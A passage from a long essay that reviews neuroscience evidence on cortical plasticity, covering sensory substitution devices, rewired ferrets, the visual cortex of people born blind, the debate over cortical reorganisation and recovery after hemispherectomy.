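The argument from the brain relies on how well the brain copes with input that nothing prepared it for, whereas Amodei's reply to his critics relied on what a newborn's brain already contains. Its first premise is that brain tissue that serves one sense can take on the work of another. Some of the evidence comes from *sensory substitution*, in which one sense's information is delivered through another, as with the tongue device that Ng and Cannell cite.

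People who cite sensory substitution devices often treat three claims as one: users extract information about the scene, the visual cortex (the region at the back of the brain that normally processes signals from the eyes) takes part, and the experience resembles sight. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, someone could learn to read Morse code from taps on the hand without using the auditory cortex or seeming to hear anything.

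### How a picture becomes touch or sound

In *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*, Bach-y-Rita wrote, "We see with our brain, not our eyes." He pointed out that the retina turns the image into pulses in the optic nerve, so the image itself never reaches the brain. He reasoned that a blind person's brain could learn to use pulses from the skin if they carried the same information.

He and his colleagues first described a device based on this idea in 1969, and *Seeing with the skin*, by White, Saunders and colleagues, gave a fuller account the next year. The user sat in a dental chair and aimed a television camera on a tripod by turning two wheels. Electronics divided the picture into a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and each square controlled one of 400 vibrators set 12 mm apart in the back of the chair. A vibrator buzzed whenever its part of the picture was bright. A white cup on a dark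 table produced a cup-shaped patch of vibration, which slid across the user's back as the camera turned.

The BrainPort works the same way but is small enough to wear. A camera on a pair of glasses sends video to a processor, which reduces each image to 400 points and delivers them as weak electric pulses through a 20 by 20 grid on the tongue. The bottom of the scene goes to the tip of the tongue and the top goes to the back.

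The vOICe turns each image into a short sound, called a soundscape. Time and stereo position stand for left and right, pitch for height, and loudness for brightness. A bright line that rises from left to right becomes a tone that climbs as it moves from the left ear to the right. The vOICe can transmit up to 25,344 pixels, about 63 times as many as the BrainPort. A later system, EyeMusic, also uses pitch and time for position but plays musical notes and adds colour. None of these devices identifies anything in the picture, so the user has to learn to do that.

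### What trained users can do

White and colleagues tested 30 blind people and more than 50 sighted ones in the chair. With the camera fixed and no correction, users could not reliably tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart after 60 trials. When the experimenters corrected their mistakes and let them sweep the camera over the shapes, users made no errors in the third set of 18 trials and answered within a second. Seven people who had been blind from birth practised for more than 40 hours each with about 25 objects, such as a cup and a telephone. A new object could take them 15 minutes to identify at first, but by the fifth attempt it often took less than ten seconds. They could also describe how objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another.

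In one experiment, White and colleagues compared touch with sight at the same resolution. Six blind users with 15 to 40 hours of practice judged which way a tilted checkerboard leaned, and six sighted people did the same while watching the chair's 400 points on a screen. The sighted group was right 97% of the time and took 2.8 seconds, compared with 83% and 8.4 seconds for the blind group. The tripod's wheels probably explain much of the delay, but not necessarily the extra errors. On an easier task, telling vertical stripes from horizontal ones, the two groups were equally accurate and almost equally fast.

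The best measurements of how much detail users perceive come from the vOICe. Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012), in *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, trained nine people, all blind from birth or early childhood, for 32.5 to 101 hours each, mostly in weekly two-hour lessons. The participants then took a standard eye test in which they said which way a letter E pointed. They heard each size of letter 16 times and passed a size if they got more than 60% right, which someone guessing would manage about once in 600 attempts.

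Their acuity ranged from 20/600 to 20/200, with a median of 20/360. A person with 20/360 acuity can recognise a letter from 20 feet that someone with normal sight can recognise from 360 feet. Five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. An earlier tongue display with 144 contacts had reached 20/860, and a retinal implant then in development had reached 20/1000. The participants took about nine seconds per letter, though nobody had asked them to hurry, and each letter appeared alone in a still picture. Striem-Amit and colleagues estimate that the median participant used about 4,500 of the roughly 25,000 pixels.

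More information in the signal can help. In *Color improves “visual” acuity via sound*, Levy-Tzedek, Riemer and Amedi (2014) gave 13 blind and 10 blindfolded people the same kind of test with EyeMusic. The participants did better when part of the letter was red.

Results with the BrainPort are more modest. In *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution use functions independently*, Lee, Nau and colleagues (2014) gave 46 blind and six sighted people 15 hours of training. All began at chance level. After training, detecting light, judging its timing and location, and making out stripes had improved in all three groups: people blind from around birth, people who lost their sight later, and sighted people. In *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck*, a study of pattern recognition with the BrainPort, only 17 of 29 blind trainees completed the programme. Some had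 made no progress after 12 hours, while others lost interest, could not feel the strongest pulses or could not keep the device in their mouths.

Good scores can also overstate what people have learned. *Word recognition* (2018) points out that many studies train and test people on the same small set of items. Someone who has practised with ten words may do well by noticing that one feels longer than the rest, which wouldn't help them recognise a new word.

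### Whether the visual cortex does the work

Brain scans show that visual areas often become active when people use these devices. One such area, LOtv, normally responds when people recognise an object by sight or touch. Amedi (2007) studied seven expert users of the vOICe, two blind and five sighted, along with five sighted people who had only memorised which soundscape went with which object. LOtv responded in the experts, who worked out shapes from the sounds, but not in the people who had memorised the pairs. It therefore seems to respond to information about shape from any sense.

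Tongue displays give similar results. In *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness*, researchers trained blind people to recognise four shapes in ten sessions of about 15 minutes. The shapes then activated part of the visual system that normally handles object recognition. Tasks involving motion instead activate the area that handles visual motion in sighted people.

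This pattern supports the idea that visual areas can work with other senses, but it fits less well with the brain argument's next step, that the cortex learns by one general method. Heimler and Amedi are among the strongest advocates of adult plasticity, yet in *Are critical periods reversible in the adult brain?* they think that brain areas have "hard-wired predispositions" for particular computations, such as analysing shape or motion. On their account, training can change which sense supplies an area, but not the type of computation it does.

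It is also unclear how much of the activity is due to training. Connolly, Acosta Navas and colleagues point out in *How does sensory substitution interact with the brain's architecture?* that a blind person's visual cortex may already respond to touch or sound before the person uses a device. Comparing scans from before and after training can show what training changed. Amedi's team scanned a 50-year-old man, blind from birth, before and after he learned to use EyeMusic. According to Medical Xpress' *The mind of a blind 'Batman' reveals that novel maps can emerge* (2021), his visual cortex afterwards contained orderly maps, in which neighbouring patches responded to similar pitches or moments in the soundscape. The earlier scans had shown no such maps. This is good evidence that training changed his brain, but it comes from one person.

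Even new activity in an area doesn't show that the area contributes to the task, because the activity could be a by-product of signals from elsewhere. Researchers can test this by briefly disrupting a small part of the cortex with magnetic pulses. The most direct evidence that the visual cortex helps device users comes from Merabet, Battelli and colleagues (2009), in *Functional recruitment of visual cortex for sound encoded object identification*. They applied the pulses to a visual area that had been active during use of the vOICe, and the ability to identify objects by sound became much worse.

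The same method has also given the opposite result, though with Braille rather than a device. In *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, Silson, Gouws and colleagues describe a man with very poor sight. Parts of his visual cortex responded when Braille characters touched his finger, but the researchers concluded that these parts played no causal role in telling the characters apart. A scan alone could not have distinguished his case from those of the vOICe users.

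### What users experience

White and colleagues found that people in the chair described feelings on their backs while the camera was still, but objects in front of them once they moved it themselves. Some ducked when a sudden turn of the zoom lever made the pattern on their backs expand. One user, a blind psychologist, had taught students for years that objects look larger as they come closer, and was delighted to experience this himself. These users had come to perceive objects at a distance, which is a feature of sight but also of hearing.

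In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* (2011), Ortiz, Poch and colleagues trained 18 blind and 10 blindfolded sighted people for an hour a day, five days a week, over three months. The participants felt lines at different angles on the palm of one hand, which they could not move, and they used no camera. In the last three weeks, seven of the blind participants said they were seeing flashes or lines of light that matched the angle of the touch. One said, "Honestly, I can see it but I do not feel it." Scalp recordings showed activity in the visual cortex of these seven but not in the other eleven blind participants.

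The other eleven learned the task just as well. Before training, the blind participants missed 15% of the lines and misjudged the angle of another 7%. By the end, both rates were below 1%, whether or not participants reported seeing anything. For this simple task, people could extract the information without visual sensations and without detectable activity in the visual cortex, although scalp recordings are imprecise and could have missed weak activity. None of the seven had been blind from birth, so the sensations may depend on early experience of sight, but several people who lost their sight as adults reported no visual sensations.

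Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how to interpret such reports. At a 2013 conference that Connolly and colleagues describe, Kevin O'Regan argued that changes in users' experience come from new skills in linking movement to sensation, not from rewiring of the cortex. Fiona Macpherson argued that activity in visual areas can't show whether someone is having a visual experience, because those areas also have non-visual functions.

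Another talk at the conference described people who wore a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north. After six weeks, they reported that they could find their way much better, but tests showed only a minor improvement. Laurent Renier reported a limit on what the devices convey. People who had been blind from birth or early childhood did not fall for illusions based on perspective, while sighted people and those who had lost their sight later did. He concluded that interpreting a picture this way depends on having once seen.

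### Speech as vibration

If the cortex could use any informative input, how that input is encoded would not matter much. Damera, Malone and colleagues tested a version of this idea at Georgetown University in *Metamodal Coupling of Vibrotactile and Auditory Speech Processing Systems* (2023). They taught 20 adults to recognise spoken words from vibrations on the skin and scanned their brains before and after training. The training used 60 words and two groups of ten adults, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Understanding How to Best Transform Speech into Tactile Vibrations* (2023).

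For one group, the vibrations rose and fell with the sound of the speech, so they kept its timing. For the other, the researchers gave each speech sound in a word a distinct pattern, rather like Morse code. Both codes made similar words feel similar, and the two groups learned to recognise the words equally well.

After training, the vibrations activated the brain areas that process heard speech, but only in the group whose code kept the timing of speech. These areas also became more closely coupled to the areas that process touch, again only in that group. In the 2021 preprint of the study, Damera and colleagues suggest that the other group had learned arbitrary pairs, as people do when they memorise foreign vocabulary. That would also describe the people in Amedi's experiment who memorised soundscapes without working out the shapes.

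Damera and colleagues conclude that a new sense can engage a brain area only if its signals match the form in which the area already represents its usual input. A shared task and nerve fibres connecting the two regions are not enough. The auditory cortex of hearing adults is sensitive to the timing of speech, so it can make little use of a code without that timing. So although people can learn many kinds of input, the brain doesn't send every kind to the area that normally does the task.

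This is a problem for the claim that sensory substitution shows any patch of cortex can learn from any data. However, the participants could all hear, and a lifetime of listening had already shaped their speech areas. Longer training with the other code might eventually have engaged these areas too, and the result might differ in people born deaf. In related research, *Can you feel what I am saying?* reports that speech-based vibrations in time with a speaker's voice helped listeners understand the speaker when other people were talking. The listeners' auditory cortex also followed the rhythm of the speaker's syllables more closely.

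### Critics and the case for better devices

Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray have compared using these devices to reading. A reader learns to get words from marks on a page but still sees the marks, and reading depends on sight without becoming a new sense. On this view, a user of the vOICe would still hear sounds and learn what they mean. The comparison fits the slow identification of single letters and the participants who memorised pairs, but it fits less well with the people who ducked in the chair or who stopped feeling the lines on their hands.

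Charles Spence argues that people can't take in complex, rapidly changing patterns through the skin, and that no amount of plasticity in the cortex is likely to change this. He expects tactile devices to remain useful for particular purposes, such as navigation, but not as a general replacement for sight.

Low everyday use supports these criticisms. Bach-y-Rita wrote of a "delay in acceptance and practical use". Cost can't fully explain this, because the vOICe software is free for blind users, and Striem-Amit and colleagues put the price of the equipment at about $200 or less.

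Trials in people's homes show that the skills can last. *Using the BrainPort Vision Pro for the performance of functional tasks*, by Grant, Maeng and colleagues, describes a trial in which participants had ten hours of training and were still better at recognising objects, identifying words and getting around after a year. At least two of the researchers worked for the manufacturer. An earlier, similar trial, which Grant, Spencer and colleagues describe in *The Functional Performance of the BrainPort V100 Device*, required participants to use the device for a year, so it can't show how many people would choose to. It also had no comparison group, so any improvement could come partly from practice with the tests.

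Supporters reply that the devices and the training are at fault. In *Autoencoding sensory substitution*, Tóth (2019) notes that learning to use sound-based devices at a practical level takes months, and he blames the way they convert images to sound. A longer soundscape can carry more detail, but the delay makes it harder to connect with what the hands are touching. The usual codes also reserve sounds for patterns of pixels that never occur in real scenes, and they don't account for the way a low tone can drown out a slightly higher one. Tóth trained a neural network to produce shorter sounds for a limited range of images. After a few hours of practice, people could distinguish hand postures or reach for objects on a table with better than chance accuracy, though the only person who learned the hand postures was Tóth himself, blindfolded for five days.

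Better codes would probably help, as the results with colour suggest, but they can't remove every limit. Tóth himself notes that the auditory pathway has about 30,000 nerve fibres, while the optic nerve has more than a million. White and colleagues attributed the limits of touch to the coarse display rather than the skin. Yet they found that switching off half the vibrators made surprisingly little difference to how well people detected small details, which suggests that more vibrators alone would not have helped much.

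The first premise of the brain argument therefore holds in a limited form. Adults can learn to use input that neither evolution nor experience prepared them for, even if they have been blind since birth. But they learn more slowly and perceive less than people do through the original sense. In the vOICe study, participants had an average of 73 hours of lessons and reached an acuity that most eye clinics would still class as severe impairment. Such learning doesn't by itself show that brain tissue has changed its function, since a person can master a new code using areas already suited to the task.

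## Cortex that receives unusual input: rewired ferrets and people born blind

Most people who learn to use the vOICe or a tongue display are adults whose brains developed long before they tried the device. A stronger test of the brain argument is to change the input to a piece of cortex before it has developed. Researchers have done this surgically in newborn ferrets, the kind of experiment that Ng and Cannell cite. The closest human counterpart is blindness from birth, because the visual cortex then develops without normal signals from the eyes.

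### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and the ears reach the cortex through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. In 1988, Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported that they had made nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes grow into the part that normally carries signals from the ears, so that the auditory cortex received visual signals.

*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. Researchers destroy part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that bring sound to the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory part of the thalamus, which has lost its own input. If researchers cut the fibres for touch instead, the eye's fibres grow into the part of the thalamus that handles touch.

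Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1990), in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets organised the new signals into a two-dimensional map of the retina, and therefore of the scene in front of the animal. The auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequencies, from low to high.

A decade later, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for a more specific feature of visual cortex. Many cells there respond most strongly to edges at one particular angle. Neighbouring cells respond to similar angles, and in places the angles change in order around a central point, like the vanes of a pinwheel. The study used 17 adult ferrets, six of which had undergone the surgery one day after birth, before fibres from the thalamus have grown into the cortex.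 The surgery left the later route from the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex intact and changed only the activity that reached the cortex along it.

Sharma and colleagues showed four rewired and three normal ferrets striped patterns at different angles. To see where cells were active, they measured tiny changes in the light reflected from the exposed cortex. They also injected a dye that labels the cells connected to a given spot.

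| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to one angle over others | Strong | Equally strong | No visual signal found |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None found |
| Clusters of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Spacing of the clusters | Most regular | In between | Least regular |
| Main direction of the connections | Side to side | Side to side | Front to back |

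Single cells in the rewired cortex were as selective as those in normal visual cortex and fired at about the same rate. But the map they formed was cruder, with a quarter as many pinwheels, and the patches of cells responding to the same angle were larger and less evenly spaced. When the researchers used stripes about twice as broad, the response halved in the one normal visual cortex they tested and almost disappeared in three rewired animals. Earlier recordings in Sur's laboratory had shown that rewired cells respond to larger parts of the visual field than normal cells do, and react more slowly when researchers stimulate their inputs.

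The rewired auditory cortex might resemble visual cortex because visual signals changed its circuits, or because those signals used circuits that the two areas share anyway. The bottom three rows of the table support the first explanation, because connections within the rewired cortex differed from those in normal auditory cortex. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that connections between the two hemispheres also changed.

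According to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*, the auditory thalamus kept its normal arrangement of cells, even though the fibres from each eye gathered in separate clusters, as they do in the visual thalamus. Later work in Sur's laboratory found that a chemical gradient already present in the auditory thalamus helps the arriving fibres arrange themselves. So the order in the new map came partly from the tissue that received the signals.

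### What the ferrets could do

A map in the cortex is useful to an animal only if the rest of its brain can interpret it. In the same issue of *Nature*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur reported tests on ferrets with one rewired hemisphere. The animals learned to collect a reward on one side after a light and on the other side after a sound (BioProcess Online, 2000). The researchers then showed lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets went to the side for lights, though they should have gone to the side for sounds if they experienced all activity in the auditory cortex as sound.

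Destroying the visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side made no significant difference, so the ferrets weren't relying on what remained of the usual route. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex severely reduced their response to light but not to sound. The ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, although they saw less detail than they would through a normal one.

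These results are the best evidence for the brain argument's first premise. An area that normally handles sound developed a map of visual angles, and the animals depended on that area to see. But the surgery creates a route that no ferret would otherwise have, and the rewired cortex never worked as well as normal visual cortex. The experiments also tested only whether one sensory area could substitute for another.

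### The visual cortex of people born blind

In 1996, Sadato and colleagues scanned people who had been blind from an early age as they read Braille. The scans, which use a radioactive tracer to measure brain activity, showed that the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, was active. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites this finding to support the sweeping view that the neocortex is essentially a blank slate at birth, and says that the visual areas supplanted the area for touch.

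In 1997, Cohen and colleagues tested whether blind readers need this activity, using magnetic pulses as Merabet's team later did with users of the vOICe. The readers made twice as many errors when the researchers aimed the pulses at the back of the head as when they fired them into the air. This suggests that the visual cortex helps blind people read, but Braille involves language as well as touch, so the result doesn't show what the visual cortex contributes. In 2004, Amedi and colleagues found that pulses over the primary visual cortex also impaired blind people's processing of word meanings in a task that didn't involve touch.

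Marina Bedny and colleagues have studied such higher functions most closely. In their experiments, blind and sighted people in a scanner listened to sentences or strings of nonsense words, or judged whether two equations or two sentences were equivalent. In the blind participants, some parts of the visual cortex responded more to sentences than to nonsense, while others responded more to equations than to sentences. Bedny reports in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) that activity in these areas depends on the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of equations. Her former student Shipra Kanjlia, in *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking* (2020), describes the absence of vision as affecting many higher cognitive domains.

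Bedny concludes that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could develop any of a broad range of unrelated functions. If she is right, blindness changes cortical function more radically than rewiring did in the ferrets, because visual and auditory cortex both analyse signals from a sense organ, while grammar and arithmetic have little in common with detecting edges.

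### The case against reorganisation

The most thorough challenge to all this evidence is Makin and Krakauer's *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), a review in *eLife*. They accept that blind people, deaf animals and patients with brain injuries can develop impressive abilities, and that their brains change. But they argue that no area takes on a function it didn't already have the capacity for, and conclude that reorganisation in this sense "does not exist".

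Makin and Krakauer define reorganisation as a change in an area's local processing that gives it a new functional role, one outside the capacity of the same area in a normal brain. They set three conditions:

- *New input.* The area receives signals that it doesn't normally receive. For an area that controls movement, the equivalent is a new output.
- *New computation.* The area does something with its input that the same area in a normal brain doesn't do.
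- *Relevance.* The animal or person actually uses the new input and computation.

They propose instead that connections and abilities that are normally weak become stronger. Connections between cells that are often active together strengthen, and cells that lose their main input become more responsive to what remains. These ordinary mechanisms can greatly change how active an area is without changing what it computes. A blind person's visual cortex might always have received faint signals about sound or touch, which vision would normally have masked. In their view, the structure of the cortex limits such changes throughout life, explicitly including early development.

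Another experiment shows the difference most clearly. In 1963, Wiesel and Hubel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. Afterwards, nearly all the cells they recorded in the visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open, and the kittens saw very poorly with the other. In normal cats, most of these cells respond to both eyes, so Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cells already had the input they needed and that one set of connections became stronger. Textbooks often say instead that the open eye took over the closed eye's territory. Researchers' maps give that impression because they label each spot with the eye it responds to more. A cell that responds slightly more to the left eye looks the same as one that responds only to the left eye, so a small shift in balance looks like a takeover.

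The rewired ferrets are harder to explain this way. Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex received a new input and that the orientation map was a new response. They argue that the ferrets' behaviour required only detecting a light, a generic operation that auditory cortex can perform on any signal. Nobody tested whether the ferrets used the map to judge angles. Makin and Krakauer also quote the original researchers' suggestion that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

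This objection is only partly convincing. Distinguishing coarse from fine stripes is more demanding than detecting a light, although it still doesn't require judging angles. The changed connections inside the auditory cortex also go beyond stronger responses to a familiar input. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that early input can shape how a piece of cortex is organised. They could reply that the visual input was not entirely new, because *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* documents neurons in the auditory cortex of ordinary ferrets that respond to light. But scattered cells that respond to light don't amount to a visual map, and Sharma's team found no such map in the two normal ferrets it checked.

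The suggestion that sensory areas perform similar operations resembles Mountcastle's idea of a uniform cortex, so a person could reject reorganisation and still think that much of the cortex works in the same way. Makin and Krakauer limit the similarity to areas with a similar structure. They point out that nobody knows whether the ferret experiment would have worked if the visual fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure from sensory areas.

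### The same evidence from blindness, reinterpreted

Makin and Krakauer have several objections to the evidence from blind people. Cohen's pulses disrupted Braille reading more when aimed at the visual cortex than at the area that handles touch from the reading hand. If the visual cortex had merely taken over some of the work of touch, it shouldn't have contributed more than the touch area. The effects of repeated pulses also spread to other parts of the brain, so the experiment can't show exactly which tissue mattered.

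They also argue that most of the activity is in higher visual areas, which come after the primary visual cortex, and that these areas were never purely visual. Sighted people use one of them to recognise written words, and it also becomes active when they learn to read Braille by touch. Another responds to body parts, whether sighted people see them or blind people feel them. Mattioni and colleagues (2020) played sounds from different categories of object to blind and sighted people. In both groups, they could tell to some extent which category a person was hearing from activity in the higher visual areas. The pattern of similarities between categories in blind listeners was close to the pattern in sighted people looking at pictures.

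On this evidence, each area keeps its usual job but receives its information through another sense. That agrees with Heimler and Amedi's view of built-in predispositions and with LOtv's response to shape from any sense, but it doesn't explain why some areas respond to grammar or equations. Makin and Krakauer say there is no decisive evidence that the primary visual cortex processes language or mathematics at all, because the experiments leave too many other explanations open. They don't claim that it has a latent ability to process grammar.

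Experiments on deaf cats provide better evidence than human scans because researchers can switch off a small brain area by cooling it. Lomber and colleagues (2010) compared three deaf cats with three hearing cats. The deaf cats were better at only two visual tasks, locating things at the far edge of their vision and detecting motion. Cooling an auditory area that normally helps locate sounds reduced their performance on the location task to the level of the hearing cats. Cooling a neighbouring area involved in auditory space had the same effect on motion detection.

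In a further experiment on three cats that had lost their hearing eight days after birth, Meredith and colleagues (2011) cooled another area that normally helps locate sounds. The cats could then hardly locate anything by sight on the side opposite the cooled area. The same cooling did not impair this ability in hearing cats. The deaf cats clearly depended on auditory tissue to see where things were, which meets Makin and Krakauer's condition of relevance. But the area was still locating things, so its computation hadn't changed. Some cells in this area also respond to light in hearing cats, though fewer than in deaf cats. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where a change of function would have been more surprising, did not affect vision.

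Makin and Krakauer regard restored sight as perhaps the most striking counterargument. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children born with them, some as old as 12, and the children could see something immediately. If other functions had taken over their visual cortex, restored sight should have been useless to them, at least until their brains undid the change. They were even susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. The Ponzo result is hard to reconcile with Renier's finding that people blind from an early age don't fall for perspective illusions, though his participants perceived the pictures through a sensory substitution device.

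The cataract cases are strong evidence against a complete takeover but weaker evidence against a partial one. An area could respond to speech in a blind child and still respond to light once the cataracts are removed. Some light may also have passed through the cataracts, as Makin and Krakauer acknowledge. To show that visual circuits don't need early input, they cite a study in which fish developed working visual circuits without any neural activity. Other studies have found that people who gain sight after growing up blind have difficulty combining information from different senses, so growing up without vision does have lasting effects.

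### The case for flexible developing cortex

A year later, Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) set out the opposing view in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*. They argue that the visual cortex of people born blind becomes part of networks for higher cognition, which also include areas at the front and sides of the brain. These areas have long-range connections to the visual cortex in everyone. Signals from the eyes dominate activity in a sighted child's visual cortex, but in a blind child, signals from these other areas dominate, and the visual cortex develops to help with their functions, including language and reasoning.

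Saccone and colleagues think that inborn connections determine which information can reach an area of cortex, while experience and the person's needs determine which function develops there. In their view, the same connections can therefore lead to very different functions, but an area can't learn just any function. Makin and Krakauer agree that the connections limit what can change, but the two sides disagree about whether the cortex receiving those connections has its own computation from the start.

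*A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* overlaps with both positions. It says that the brain's main fibre tracts are largely fixed before birth and that specialisation follows from them. For example, one area of children's cortex has distinctive connections before they learn to read, and later divides into a part for words and a part for faces. The paper also cites the ferret experiments to show that rerouting a tract is enough to change what an area responds to. This account supports limits on plasticity, but the limits come from where the fibres go and not necessarily from a computation fixed in the local tissue.

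Bedny's group has since studied newborns to find where this development starts. In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, Tian and colleagues compared brain scans of 475 infants, most of them only a few weeks old, with those of 30 adults born blind and 50 sighted adults. The participants had no task during the scans, and the researchers measured how closely activity in different brain areas rose and fell together, a rough guide to how strongly the areas interact.

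In sighted adults, activity in the higher visual areas was more closely linked to areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults it was the other way round. The infants' higher visual areas resembled those of the blind adults, and their primary visual cortex fell between the two adult groups. The sighted adult pattern therefore seems to be partly a product of seeing, rather than a default that blindness changes.

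These results give each side some support. The link to the prefrontal cortex is present in infants, so blindness didn't create it, which fits Makin and Krakauer's view that change builds on existing connections. But blind adults also have specialised links that the infants mostly lacked. In these adults, the visual areas that respond to language are most closely linked to prefrontal areas for language, and those that respond to mathematics are most closely linked to prefrontal areas for mathematics. In infants, all the visual areas were linked more closely to the prefrontal areas for mathematics than to those for language. This difference between infants and adults fits the idea that specialisation develops through use. However, the infants' link to the mathematical areas was strongest in the visual areas that later respond to mathematics in blind people, which hints at an early bias. It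 is also difficult to match small areas in an infant's brain to those in an adult's.

The larger limitation is that the connections reported in Tian's paper don't establish how infants' visual areas function. A reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, points out that nobody has tested whether these areas respond to sounds or language as those of blind adults do. The connections could also run indirectly through some other part of the brain. Since the study compared different people at different ages, it can't show when the sighted pattern develops.

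Amaral and colleagues (2024) found that the visual cortex's connections vary among people born blind but remain stable within each person. Ella Striem-Amit, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2024) that the visual cortex might even be used differently in different blind people. If so, that would be hard to reconcile with a fixed function for each area. So far, though, the evidence concerns the connections, not what the cortex is used for.

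The dispute remains open. The 2026 review *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* presents the connection-based account as a development of Bedny's earlier account, with more emphasis on how existing connections interact with experience and need.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "capacity". If any new ability counts as proof that the capacity already existed, no experiment could demonstrate reorganisation. Makin and Krakauer's argument is stronger when they can point to the same capacity in sighted people or hearing cats, because other researchers can check for it.

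For blindness, the most useful comparison would therefore be whether researchers can tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which of two sentence structures a person is hearing, in blind people and in blindfolded sighted people. Success in both groups would suggest a latent capacity, while success only in the blind group would suggest a new one, provided that the sentences didn't also differ in difficulty or in how much attention they required. Makin and Krakauer themselves say that an area which reliably distinguishes something it normally can't would be evidence of a new computation. They add that the rest of the brain might not use the information, so researchers would also have to disrupt the area and show that people understood grammar less well but could still do an equally difficult task of another kind. This is hard to do in humans as long as the effects of the magnetic pulses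 used to disrupt an area spread beyond it.

Animal experiments could be more decisive. Researchers could train rewired ferrets to judge the angle of a line, then destroy or cool the auditory cortex. If the ferrets lost the ability, the new map would meet all three of Makin and Krakauer's conditions. Researchers could also test how general the cortex is by sending visual fibres to an area with a very different structure. If an orientation map formed there as well, circuits shared by sensory areas would not easily explain it. If none formed, the ferret result would apply only among sensory areas, and it would be much weaker evidence that the whole cortex uses a single learning method.

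Scans of blind and sighted children as they grow up could show when the visual cortex begins to respond to language. Saccone and colleagues' account implies that the responses should develop gradually, with experience of language. If sighted infants already had these responses and they faded as vision developed, that would better fit a latent capacity that vision normally suppresses. Children waiting for cataract surgery could provide another test. If the same patch of cortex responded to grammar before the operation and to light afterwards, it would be hard to argue that the patch had a single fixed function or that language had permanently replaced vision.

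### Newborn and adult cortex

All these results depend heavily on age. The ferrets had surgery before fibres from the thalamus had reached the cortex. When Wiesel and Hubel closed one eye of adult cats, the balance between the eyes changed far less than in kittens. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity* concludes that cortex switches from one sense to another on a large scale only in people who lack the first sense from birth, not in those who lose it as adults.

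The limit seems to be on changing an area's function, not on activating it. Sighted adults can activate a visual area by learning Braille, and the people who reported flashes of light when Ortiz's team touched their palms had all lost their sight after birth. Both findings fit Makin and Krakauer's account, in which training strengthens existing links, and neither requires an adult brain area to learn a new kind of computation.

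The experiments on rewired newborn animals support the claim that input helps to determine what a piece of sensory cortex becomes. They don't show that an area can start again once it has specialised, and the visual cortex of people born blind has had a lifetime to develop around the input it does receive. People who make the argument from the brain often cite the newborn animals alongside adults who learn to use a camera, as though both showed the same flexibility.

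## Recovery after brain injury, surgery and amputation

Rewired ferrets and people born blind have an intact cortex that receives unusual signals. After a stroke or brain surgery, the tissue is gone, so if a lost ability comes back, another part of the brain must have taken it over. People who think the cortex learns by one general method often cite such recoveries. But a recovery supports that view much less if the area that took over was already suited to the task than if almost any part of the cortex could have done so. After an amputation, the cortex survives but loses its usual input.

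### Living with one hemisphere

Each half of the brain, or hemisphere, controls movement on the opposite side of the body and receives touch and vision from that side. When severe epilepsy affects most of one hemisphere, surgeons sometimes remove that hemisphere (hemispherectomy) or leave it in place and cut its connections to the rest of the brain (hemispherotomy).

Some abilities never fully return. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys*, which also reviews human patients, reports lasting blindness in half the visual field and a weaker sense of touch, especially in the hand and forearm. According to *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery*, patients lose fine control of the opposite hand and foot, but most who could walk before the operation still can, and their thinking usually stays about the same.

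Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and 11 years. Like Tian's team with infants, they measured links between brain areas while people were at rest, here among 200 small regions. In healthy people, the regions form seven networks, including those for vision, movement and attention. Links within each network were about as strong in the six patients as in 1,482 healthy people. Links between networks were unusually strong, above the 95th percentile in four patients and above the 90th in another.

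Kliemann and colleagues suggest that the stronger links may help one hemisphere do the work of two, but later results make this doubtful. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found the same increase in a man who had the operation as an adult, so it isn't limited to children. A conference abstract, *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, reports that links between networks were stronger in disconnected hemispheres than in working ones.

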